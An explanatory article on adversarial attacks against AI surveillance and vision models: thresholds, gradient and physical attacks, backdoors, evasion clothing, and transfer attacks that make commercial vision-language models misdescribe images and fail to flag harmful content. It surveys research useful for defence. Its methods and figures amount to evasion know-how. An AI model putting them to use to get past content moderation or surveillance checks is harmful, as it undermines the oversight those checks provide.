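# Adversarial attacks on AI surveillance systems, and false alerts in physical and virtual environments

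## How does an AI surveillance system turn images into alerts, and where can it be attacked?

AI surveillance systems analyse images of people and places and notify someone, or act on their own, when they find something an operator wants to know about, such as a weapon, a face on a list, a person in a closed area or unusual behaviour. They exist largely because there is more video than people can watch. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, put the number of installed cameras at more than one billion and cite studies in which people monitoring screens became less attentive after a fairly short time. Related software checks faces at office doors and bank logins, and monitors players in online worlds.

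An adversarial attack on an AI surveillance system is a deliberate manipulation of its input data so that the system reports something false or fails to report something true. Where an attacker can do this depends on how the system is built.

### From camera to alert

A surveillance camera's lens and sensor turn light into a grid of pixels, a chip corrects the exposure and colour, and an encoder compresses the video so the network can carry it. These steps remove fine detail, so a faint pattern that fools a model when researchers add it directly to an image file may be lost before a real camera's picture reaches the model.

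The next stage depends on what the operator wants to know. A detector draws boxes around objects and gives each one a class ("person", "knife") and a confidence score. A face recogniser converts a face into a face embedding, a list of numbers (512 in Dumitru and Spînu's system), and searches for the closest embedding on file. If the closest is too different, the software labels the face unknown. Developers train an anomaly scorer on footage of ordinary activity instead of giving it a list of forbidden things. It gives each new stretch of video an anomaly score, a number for how unusual that stretch looks. A tracker links a person's boxes from frame to frame into a single path.

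In *YUTELA*, Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues (2026) ran a complete chain of this kind for 170 hours on 31 existing CCTV cameras at a college campus, a nightlife complex, a public market and an arts centre. A small computer at each site detected people and objects, tracked the people, estimated the positions of their joints and scored their movements. Alerts about objects went straight to the cloud service that notifies users, while behaviour scores first went to a central server, which compared them with past activity to filter out false positives. When the researchers staged events at busy hours, the average delay from camera to alert ranged from 6.8 seconds for an object on the campus to 15.4 seconds for behaviour at the nightlife complex.

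Each stage uses only the output of the stage before it. If the detector draws no box around a person, the tracker has no path to extend and the anomaly scorer has no movement to score. But later stages can also correct an error. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that hiding a person from the detector in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers that person's identity over the following frames.

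An alert usually goes to a person. The system in *Beyond the Interface* (2026) sends users a video clip with a yes-or-no question, stores the answer as plus or minus one, and feeds it back to the model as training data. Other systems act without asking anyone, for example by opening a door or keeping it shut. Dumitru and Spînu's software keeps a full log of detections and a separate list of alarms, and it holds back repeat alarms about the same subject for a set time to avoid overwhelming operators. Someone can still search or steal the log long after a guard has dismissed an alert.

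### The alert threshold

The system turns a model's score into a decision for guards by comparing it with an alert threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the system notifies someone or takes an action. The invented weapon-detector scores below show the effect of moving the threshold.

| Object in view | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife in plain view | 0.93 | alert | alert | alert |
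| Umbrella | 0.74 | false alert | false alert | no alert |
| Knife half hidden by a sleeve | 0.66 | alert | missed | missed |
| Phone | 0.55 | false alert | no alert | no alert |

The lowest threshold detects both knives but also produces two false alerts, which are notifications of a threat that does not exist. The highest produces no false alerts but results in one missed detection, a real threat that the system fails to report. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the umbrella scores higher than the half-hidden knife.

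To hide the plain knife, an attacker only has to push its score below the alert threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, the score must drop by a little over 0.13; at 0.5, it must drop by more than 0.43. An operator who raises the threshold to reduce false alerts therefore makes it easier to hide a threat and harder to fake one.

Dumitru and Spînu measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed fires in a fire and smoke detector. On 4,306 still images, extra filters for confidence, size and colour cut the false-alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but the share of real fires detected fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. On video, they also required a detection to persist over several consecutive frames before the system raised an alarm. False alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to one, and the system still caught 23 of 24 fires. The test used only 49 clips, but the improvement makes sense because a real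 fire lasts for many frames, while a glint or a puff of steam often does not. Under this rule, an attacker faking a threat has to sustain it across several frames, but someone hiding may only need to interrupt the run of detections.

Anomaly scorers have a harder task because "unusual" is loosely defined. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) tested a deliberately simple scorer on four public video collections, without any attacker. When training and test footage came from the same collection, its average AUROC (the chance that a model scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one) was 70.4%. On footage from a different collection it was 49.9%, about the same as guessing. At a threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal frames, the median result was about 31,931 false alarms an hour, or nearly nine in ten frames. That figure counts every frame separately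 at ten frames a second, so a product that merges neighbouring frames into one alert would send far fewer. Rashidi also notes that the events labelled as anomalies include bicycles on a footpath and people running, so even a correct alert often concerns nothing dangerous.

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, and British police forces choose their own match threshold. Brian Sims, in *Security Matters*, quoted a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, which found that at a threshold of 0.6 the system matched 89% of the people it should have and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. The trade outlet ID Tech Wire reported a single false match at 0.62 in the same test and none at 0.64. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the laboratory now recommends 0.64, though forces can go lower.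 The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* guidance warns forces against chasing the highest recognition rate, because officers may then get more false alerts than they can handle. The College also advises that, in most settings, false alerts should affect no more than one in 1,000 passers-by.

Actual deployments have done much better than that. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) records a six-hour deployment on Ilford High Street on 6 January, when an estimated 18,285 faces passed the cameras and the watchlist held 16,843 people. The system gave 12 alerts, all correct, and officers made seven arrests. At the College's maximum false alert rate, the same deployment could have produced 18 false alerts. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, the force reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% across more than three million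 faces, or roughly ten people.

The police log doesn't list people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, because nobody knows who they were. Missed detections usually leave no record or witness, so successful attempts to evade the system are much harder to count than successful attempts to trigger a false alert, which leaves a record and often an angry witness.

### What an attacker can reach

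In 2014, researchers reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023, *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*). An input that someone has deliberately changed or designed so that a model gives the wrong output is called an adversarial example. The change is called a perturbation, and attackers usually compute it by working out which alterations move the model's output most. A perturbation can be invisible in a digital image, but one shown to a camera has to survive printing, bad light and a moving body, so physical versions tend to be bold patterns on shirts, posters or glasses frames.

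How well an attacker can design an attack depends on their access to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the results. In between, an attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and treats white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

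The distinction is less clear for security cameras. A person in front of a CCTV camera doesn't see the detector's score, so even trial and error is difficult. But attackers can develop an attack on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists transfer attacks among the standard black-box methods. Surveillance developers often start from the same public components. Yao and colleagues and Dumitru and Spînu, for example, separately chose detectors from the openly available YOLO family. An attacker who is unfamiliar with a particular system may therefore still know a very similar detector well.

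The attacks described so far change only the input to a finished model, which NIST calls evasion. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples from which the model learns. Surveillance systems that keep learning after installation remain exposed to this. Yao and colleagues' system retrained each camera's anomaly model after collecting about a million frames with usable body poses. Collecting them took 19.4 hours on average at the nightlife complex. The system trained on frames it had itself labelled normal. The researchers acknowledge that abnormal activity the system fails to detect can enter the training data, until the model gradually treats it as ordinary. They describe this happening by accident, and nobody in their study tried to exploit it, but a patient attacker could in principle cause it deliberately. False answers to the yes-or-no questions in *Beyond the Interface* would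 be another way to poison a system.

Where a false image enters a face-checking system determines which defences can work. A presentation attack shows a false face or object to a genuine camera; NIST's *Presentation Attack* glossary entry covers anything presented to the sensor in order to interfere with the system. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the software. The examples in NIST's *injection attack* entry include a forged video of a user and a falsified picture of an identity document. Many liveness checks, which test whether a face belongs to a living person present at the camera, look for signs of a mask or a screen in front of the lens, so they can miss an injected video that never passes through one. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) marks nine points of attack on a biometric system. Presentation is the first and injection the second, and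 the others include the comparison, the score, the final decision and the database of stored faces. Altering a score or a database usually means breaking into a computer, which NIST leaves to ordinary cybersecurity.

### Four harms, and the difference between an attack and an accident

A missed detection usually begins at the detector or the tracker, when something in the scene pushes a score below the threshold or splits a person's path in two. It can also begin with training data poisoned weeks before the event. A false alert begins at the detector, the face recogniser or the anomaly scorer, and does harm when a guard or police officer believes it. Dela Cruz and colleagues note that attackers can also flood a system with ghost detections to distract the operators. A real event can then go unnoticed among the false alerts.

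Wrongful admission, in which the system accepts the wrong person, starts at the camera in a presentation attack and just behind it in an injection attack. In both cases, it takes effect when the software compares faces. It can also expose data if the door or account that opens leads to stored footage or face embeddings. The model itself can expose data more directly. NIST describes attacks in which someone who is only allowed to submit queries infers facts about the training data.

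All four can also occur in virtual environments. These include computer-generated worlds that people enter through accounts, avatars or headsets, and digital twins, which are virtual copies of a real site or machine that sensor data keeps current. Monitoring software in an online world may have no camera and instead receive avatar movements, chat and uploaded images as data. A perturbation then doesn't have to work when printed or in bad light. A digital twin still depends on physical sensors, so a false reading from one of them becomes a false event in the copy.

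These harms can all occur without an attacker. A detector can miss a knife because the corridor is dark, and most publicly known incidents were accidents, including the alert at Kenwood High School in Maryland over a student's bag of crisps. Checking large numbers of people can be enough to cause false alerts. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a screening system that checks each person against 1,000 indicators. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and so matches five on average. If the system flags anyone who matches 15 or more, an innocent person has only about a 0.02% chance of being flagged. Even so, in a city of a million innocent people, it flags about 226. Pollanen's example concerns records such as locations and purchases, but a small error rate also produces many false alerts when a camera network checks millions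 of faces.

NIST defines an attack on a model's accuracy as "deliberate interference", but an alert cannot show intent. A guard sees the same alert whether a harmless object happened to resemble a gun or someone designed it to. Calling an incident an attack requires evidence from outside the alert, such as the altered object, the injected file, or an admission from the person who made it.

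## How is an adversarial image or object made?

Attackers make most adversarial examples by solving an optimisation problem, in which they search for the small change to an image that makes the model most wrong. Developers train a model with a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the loss is small, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image until the loss is large.

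Call the original image x, the correct answer y, the model's parameters θ and the loss J. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that will

maximise J(θ, x′, y), while no pixel of x′ differs from the same pixel of x by more than ε.

The limit ε (epsilon) keeps the picture looking the same to a person. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, an ε of 0.01 lets each pixel change by up to a hundredth of the range, or about two and a half of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file stores brightness.

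An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as "umbrella" for a knife, and makes the loss for that answer as small as possible. Targeted attacks are harder. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), altered images fooled Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model 67% of the time but steered it to the chosen description only 26% of the time. Instead of the loss, an attacker can optimize whatever number the system acts on, such as a detector's confidence or an anomaly score.

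### Why tiny changes add up

The quickest way to an approximate solution comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per pixel that gives the direction and steepness in which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. Anyone who has the model's parameters can compute it with the same procedure that developers use in training. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction:

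x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

A simple threat detector shows why this works. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score s, and converts the score to a threat probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.01. A harmless picture has a score of −0.5, which gives a threat probability of 38%, below the alert threshold of 50%.

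The attacker brightens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds an average of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, but there are 10,000 of them, so the score rises by 1.0, from −0.5 to +0.5. The probability rises from 38% to 62%, and the system sends a false alert. Reversing the changes would lower the probability for a real threat from 62% to 38%, and the system would miss it.

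Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 instead of 1.0. This is why a model can work well on grainy camera images and still fail on a much fainter pattern that an attacker has computed.

In general the score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. More pixels therefore let the attacker shift the score further, even though no single pixel changes by more. For a model this simple, the gradient-sign step is the exact solution. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a similar model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although they used a much larger ε of 0.25, which a person would notice but which would leave the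 digits readable.

They were only partly right in arguing that large neural networks fail for the same reason, because the networks behave almost linearly around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version, and found more bends in that direction than in a random one. The sum above explains how small changes can add up, but a real network's response to those changes curves.

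The curvature matters to an attacker because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where it was computed. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the single step gave error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, for any ε between 2 and 32 brightness levels out of 255. Raising the limit sixteenfold therefore barely helped the attacker.

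Projected gradient descent makes a stronger attack within the same limit by taking many small steps. With an ε of 0.01, the attacker might change each pixel by 0.002, recompute the gradient for the new image and repeat. After each step, the software brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit (the "projection"). It also keeps every pixel within the range that an image file can store, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping. If the gradient changes, the attacker can reverse a change that started in the wrong direction. The method is called "descent" because maximising the loss is the same as minimising its negative.

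### From an image file to a physical object

These methods assume that the attacker can set every pixel the model receives, which someone standing in front of a camera can't do. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, divides a physical attack into four steps: the attacker computes the perturbation, the attacker manufactures it, a camera captures it, and the model processes the resulting image.

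A pattern meant to fool a camera has to work from different angles and in different light. Suppose a detector registers a person when its confidence reaches 0.5. Pattern A cuts that confidence to 0.05 when the wearer faces the camera, but leaves it at 0.85 from the side and 0.80 at dusk. Pattern B cuts it to 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 in the same three conditions. An attacker who optimises only for the front view will choose A and be detected after turning sideways. Pattern B gives a lower average confidence, 0.40 compared with 0.57 for A, and stays below the threshold in all three conditions.

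Expectation over transformation builds this average into the optimisation. At each step the software applies random changes of angle, distance and lighting to the pattern, works out the loss for each version, and improves the average:

maximise the average of J(θ, t(x′), y) over random viewing conditions t

Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used this method against traffic sign recognition in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (NDSS security conference, February 2026). They simulated viewing angles up to 35 degrees from head-on, lighting up to 20% brighter or darker, motion blur, and small errors in lining up the pattern with the sign. They kept to ranges they could justify from real roads, because it is hard to find any working pattern if the conditions vary too much. A pattern can also do very well in most conditions and fail in one, so a good average doesn't guarantee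 that it will work on a particular camera.

Printing adds two more constraints. A screen can show colours that a printer's inks cannot reproduce, so the attacker adds a penalty that grows as a pattern's colours move away from the printable ones. A second penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth patches of colour over fine speckle. From ten metres away, a camera blends fine speckle into a flat grey and the attack fails. Both penalties make the pattern somewhat less effective in digital tests but help it work once printed.

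Coarser patterns aren't always much less effective. Zimmer and colleagues built their patterns from small squares and compared square sizes in simulation. On average, squares two pixels wide worked in 88% of attempts, single pixels in 83%, and squares four pixels wide in 76%.

### Why a patch can be large and visible

With an adversarial patch, the attacker can ignore the limit ε and use any colour at any strength, but only inside one region, such as a poster or the front of a shirt. In the simple detector above, a patch covering 500 of the 10,000 pixels (5% of the picture) could raise the score by 1.0, as much as the faint change to every pixel did, if each pixel in the patch changed by 0.2 in the harmful direction (500 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 1.0).

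People will see the patch, but they see odd patterns on bags and T-shirts every day and have no reason to connect one with a camera. The limit ε is meant to keep changes from being noticed, but an attack on a street can avoid notice in other ways. Wei and colleagues describe a three-way conflict between an attack's effect on the model, its inconspicuousness to people, and its robustness to changing conditions. Most published methods give up some of one to get more of another. This trade-off is hard to manage for adversarial clothing, which has to work on a moving body.

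An attacker can use light to put a pattern on an object without leaving anything on it. Zimmer and colleagues projected a pattern onto a traffic sign by shining an infrared torch through a printed transparent film. Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, so a camera without an infrared filter records discoloured squares on a sign that looks ordinary to a passer-by. The equipment cost less than $50, whereas an infrared projector costs tens of thousands of dollars.

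Ten patterns were tested for each of five goals, which included hiding a sign, making a stop sign be recognized as a speed limit sign, and making one speed limit be recognized as another. All of them worked indoors with a stationary camera. Outdoors, 80% to 100% worked, depending on the goal. From a car passing at 30 km/h, the attack succeeded in 84% to 98% of the video frames.

These figures are high for a physical attack, but the light was dim. The outdoor tests took place at about 1,000 lux, roughly the level of an overcast day, while full daylight is well above 10,000. In the researchers' simulations, the attack that changed speed signs to the lowest limit worked 96% of the time in near-darkness, 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000. They also found a fairly simple countermeasure: software can count the separate shapes in an image and reject it if the pattern has added many extra edges to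 a plain sign. This cut the success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera and 25% from a moving car.

The researchers used openly available recognition models and did not test any car maker's own system. They did not test security cameras, though they expect the method to carry over to face recognition. Many security cameras move their infrared filter aside at night to see better in the dark, which would meet the study's main condition when the attack is strongest. But these cameras often have their own infrared lamps, which might wash the pattern out.

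### Attacking a model without its parameters

The gradient methods need the model's parameters. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks into those that query the target and those that rely on transfer.

The infrared study used queries. Its software placed squares at random on a picture of a sign, moved some of them, and kept the new arrangement only if the classifier's scores shifted toward the attack's goal. For the hiding attack, it stopped once the highest confidence score fell below the detection threshold. In near-darkness, the search needed 68 queries on average to make the classifier misidentify the sign. Making it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign took 376 queries and succeeded only 76% of the time. Other query-based methods use only the model's final answer, not its scores.

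Transfer matters more for CCTV, where the attacker can't see the scores. Models trained for the same job on similar data tend to learn similar features, so a change that misleads one often misleads another. Zimmer and colleagues measured this with four sign classifiers. Patterns worked more than 95% of the time on the classifier they were built for and 56% to 77% of the time on the others. Attacks that hide an object transferred between two detectors about 93% of the time.

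Adversarial images can also transfer from one task to another. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) tested images optimised to fool a classifier, unchanged, on captioning models. The attacker's chosen false object was described as part of the scene in 30% of captions for ordinary images and 41% for infrared ones.

### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, are a hard test of transfer because outsiders don't know their parameters or, in most cases, their design. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer works less well on them than on open models, because they differ more from any model the attacker can download.

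Attackers get round this by working with several open models at once. Each model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers much like a face embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar numbers. The attacker takes a photo of, say, a dog and a target picture of, say, a street market, then adjusts the dog photo within the limit ε until its embedding is close to the market's in every open model. If it is, there is a fair chance that the two embeddings will also be close in a closed model.

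Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, made a large difference by comparing a random crop of the photo with the target at each of 300 steps, instead of the whole photo. The resulting perturbations contained recognisable details of the target, whereas earlier ones had looked like even noise. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, also varied the exposure and colour balance at each step. This is close to expectation over transformation, but the aim is to keep the attack working on different models rather than in different weather.

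The table gives success rates for targeted attacks. A separate language model compared the tested model's descriptions of the altered photo and the target picture and scored their similarity from 0 to 1.

| Study | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Similarity that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, March 2025 | GPT-4.5: 95% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 78% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 37% | above 0.3 |
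| Nie and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.4: 77% | Gemini 3.1: 81% | Claude 4.6: 82% | above 0.5 |
| Jia and colleagues, October 2026, main test | GPT-5.5: 70% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 78% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82% | at least 0.5 |
| Jia and colleagues, extra test in August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81% | Claude Opus 5: 76% | at least 0.5 |

The first row is not comparable with the rest because it used a lower bar for success. When Nie and colleagues reran the 2025 attack with the stricter bar, it succeeded on GPT-5.4 only 29% of the time. Some of that drop is probably also due to better models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models against the same attacks. In the two tests by Jia and colleagues, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat more robust than the older ones, and the newer Google model was slightly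 less robust.

But the attacks have improved faster than the models. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of two earlier attacks had a success rate of 32%, about half that of the new one. Claude models, which looked fairly safe in 2025, are now among the easier targets. In May, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) had already reported success rates of 69% on Claude 4.6 and 77% on Claude 4.7.

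Letting a model reason for longer has not reliably protected it from these attacks. Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning raised their attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 from 64% to 70%. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), even an older attack worked 51% of the time on the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues suggest this is probably because the reasoning happens in text, after the part of the model that processes the image has already misprocessed it.

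Most of these tests allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps, about 6% of the range, so the perturbations are not always tiny. When Nie and colleagues halved that limit, their average success rate on six commercial models fell from 81% to 48%.

All of these attacks also deliver the altered picture as a file. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports uploading one altered image of a panda through the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, all of which described the animal as a dog. A CCTV camera would first have to photograph the pattern, and none of the success rates in the table covers that step. Compression alone may not offer much protection, though. When Jia and colleagues saved their images as moderately compressed JPEGs, average success on six commercial models fell only from 86% to 80%. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median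 of its neighbourhood reduced it to 61%.

The file-based results apply most directly where users upload images and software checks them. Nie and colleagues tested whether two commercial models would flag violent, sexual, shocking or illegal content. GPT-5.5 flagged 76% of the original images and 9% of the altered ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 66% and 1%. In some cases, the models gave a harmless description of the scene to support the wrong verdict, such as people walking near a wall.

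### Backdoors

An attacker who can access the training data can also build a weakness into the model. In a backdoor attack, they add a small number of examples that teach the model to react to a trigger. For a weapon detector, these might be photos of people holding knives beside a particular yellow sticker, all labelled as harmless. The trained model detects knives normally but misses one carried by someone wearing the sticker.

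Wei and colleagues distinguish a backdoor from poisoning in the narrow sense, where bad training data makes the model worse in general. A developer who measures accuracy will notice general damage but not a backdoor, because the test pictures contain no yellow stickers. The trigger can also be simple and easy to print, since the attacker chose it before training and doesn't need to search for a pattern that fools the model.

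The difficulty is getting access, because the attacker has to tamper with a photo collection, a training process or a finished model file before the system goes into use. However, developers who start from the same public models and data could all inherit a backdoor from a single source, and an operator who buys the finished product would have little chance of finding it.

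## Can a person be hidden from AI cameras?

A person can be hidden from AI cameras, but mostly from a detector the attacker already knows, and only part of the time. Researchers have hidden people from openly available person detectors with printed boards, patterned clothes, tape and heated fabric. In the better recent tests, the detector missed the wearer in about three quarters of the images or more. In most of these tests, the researchers had the detector's parameters, and they rarely checked whether a tracker could still follow the person using the images in which the detector did find them.

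### From a cardboard patch to patterned clothes

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, attacked YOLOv2, an early member of the YOLO family, with a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of their body. YOLOv2 gives each box one score for whether it contains any object and another for each class of object. The researchers had white-box access, so they could choose which score to attack.

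The researchers pasted their patches digitally onto a standard set of pedestrian photographs. YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found in the unaltered photos when the patch lowered the object score, but 78% when the patch lowered only the "person" score. When a square of random noise replaced the patch, YOLOv2 still found 87%.

Another drawback of attacking the class score is that the system may still detect the person but label them as something else. One patch that lowered both scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 tended to report a teddy bear instead of a person, which a guard might still notice. *VFACamou* (2026), which covers the design of clothing to evade drone cameras, also warns that lowering the "person" score can leave an accurate box around the wearer.

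Thys and colleagues also filmed people carrying a printed patch. The patch seemed to work well when people held it in the right place, but the paper gives no success rate for these tests. It worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design from the one the patch was made to fool.

A flat patch also stops working when its holder turns away from the camera. Covering a garment with copies of the patch doesn't solve this, because the camera then records pieces of several copies. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, tested this digitally, using average precision, a combined accuracy score on which 1 is perfect. The 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's score to 0.35, but sections taken at random from a tiled version lowered it only to 0.83. The researchers then trained a network to generate a repeating texture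 in which any patch-sized section would work, and random sections of this texture lowered the score to 0.36.

The researchers had the texture printed on polyester and made into clothes. Three volunteers turned slowly in front of a camera, which gave 192 frames per garment. On average across nine confidence thresholds, YOLOv2 missed the wearer 89% of the time in a dress, 77% in a T-shirt and 29% in a skirt, compared with 9% for people in a random coloured pattern. The attack almost always worked from the front and back but was weaker from the side, where less cloth was visible.

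The test conditions were easy for the attacker. The camera stood 1.38 metres above the ground and two metres from the wearer, and the attack succeeded less often at longer distances. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that a texture made to fool one detector did not work very well against others.

The make of camera also matters, because its image processing can weaken a pattern. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the 2019 patch with six cameras. YOLOv5 missed the person in 0% to 35% of the images, depending on the camera. The researchers then simulated this processing while optimising a new patch, and repeatedly adjusted the simulated settings to make the attack as hard as possible. The new patch worked in 90% to 100% of images. However, each percentage comes from only 20 images,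 and the tests used two ordinary cameras and four phones but no CCTV cameras.

Viewing angle is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that, in physical tests, camouflage clothing hid the wearer more than 90% of the time from most directions around the body.

### Night-time and thermal cameras

Printed colours do little to hide a person at night from security cameras that switch to near-infrared light. Fabrics that look very different by day reflect this light about equally, so on camera a printed pattern fades and most clothes look pale and plain.

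*Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems* (Niu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses two kinds of tape and the light from the camera's own lamps. Reflective tape sends that light back towards the lamps, which sit beside the lens, so the tape looks bright to the camera. Insulating tape looks dark because it reflects little near-infrared light.

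The researchers divided a virtual body into 31 parts and ran a black-box search, using only the detector's output, for the combination of bright and dark parts that most reduced YOLOv5's confidence. In simulation, two versions of the pattern hid 47% and 56% of people from the standard YOLOv5 model. They hid 93% and 94% from a version retrained on near-infrared footage for night vision. The retrained model was easier to fool, probably because the clothes in its new training images all looked so similar.

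With real tape on clothes, the standard model missed 76% of people at three metres, 91% at four and 96% at five. It detected 98% of people without tape. Covering the clothes entirely in reflective tape hid 32% of people, so the pattern contributed much more than brightness alone. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs behind these figures. Niu and colleagues expect the attack to suit the longer distances of real surveillance, but they didn't test it beyond five metres or on any other family of detectors. Moving the lamps away from the lens would defeat the reflective tape but make the camera bulkier.

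Thermal cameras record the heat a body gives off instead of visible light, so an attacker has to change how warm parts of the clothing appear. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested such clothing with a thermal camera at three, five and seven metres. YOLOv9 missed the wearer 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors. It also missed people in a random thermal pattern 27% of the time indoors and 23% outdoors, compared with 7% and 8% for ordinary clothes. Even a random pattern therefore gives some protection, and a study that doesn't test one can overstate how much optimising the pattern helps.

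A site can use visible-light and infrared cameras together, so that a person hidden from one can still be seen by the other. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shirt designed to fool both. It looks like a plain black T-shirt, but its outer dye turns transparent at about 30 °C. When the wearer switches on heating pads inside the shirt, a coloured pattern appears to the visible-light camera, and the pads appear as warm shapes to the infrared one. The change takes up to 50 seconds.

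The shirt also addresses a problem with earlier patterns, which were conspicuous all the time, because its pattern appears only when the dye is heated. Dela Cruz and colleagues treat the attacker's ability to choose when to start an attack as a separate feature. The dye responds to any source of heat, though, so a hot day might also reveal the pattern.

The evidence for the shirt is weaker than for the tape. In digital tests on four detectors, the coloured pattern hid 38% to 54% of people in one set of visible images, and the heat pattern hid 80% to 89% in one set of infrared images. The researchers report a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but do not say how many trials they ran. It would be surprising for a printed pattern to work so much better on a real shirt than in digital images. Their pictures show both detectors missing the wearer in a room, a lift, a shopping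 centre and a street. The visible pattern worked up to about 30 metres away and within a viewing angle of 35 degrees.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) tested clothing under two harder conditions. The detectors combined visible and thermal images before making a decision, and the cameras recorded volunteers from all directions. The volunteers stood in groups of two to four, 2 to 15 metres from the cameras. The clothing evaded several detectors that combine the images in different ways.

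### High cameras and people who walk

Most of the clothing above was designed to fool a detector in single images, often taken from about eye level. A street camera films continuously, looking down from a pole. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing for those conditions. They put a pattern on a 3D model of a moving person and rendered eight consecutive frames at a time. During optimisation, the software penalised a detection more heavily if it ended a long run of misses than a short one, which favoured patterns that would keep a person hidden.

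The researchers then printed the clothes and used a Hikvision surveillance camera to film people wearing them, with the camera mounted three metres up indoors and five metres up outdoors. YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, or 75%. This was a white-box test, because the researchers had built the pattern for that model. The paper's higher figure of 90%, for the older YOLOv2, comes from simulation.

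Ten videos of people in different postures show where the clothing was less effective. The table gives the percentage of the time the detector found the person.

| Clothing | Standing | Running | Swinging arms | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2022 texture | 8% | 49% | 61% | 53% |
| AdvSerial | 9% | 16% | 29% | 36% |

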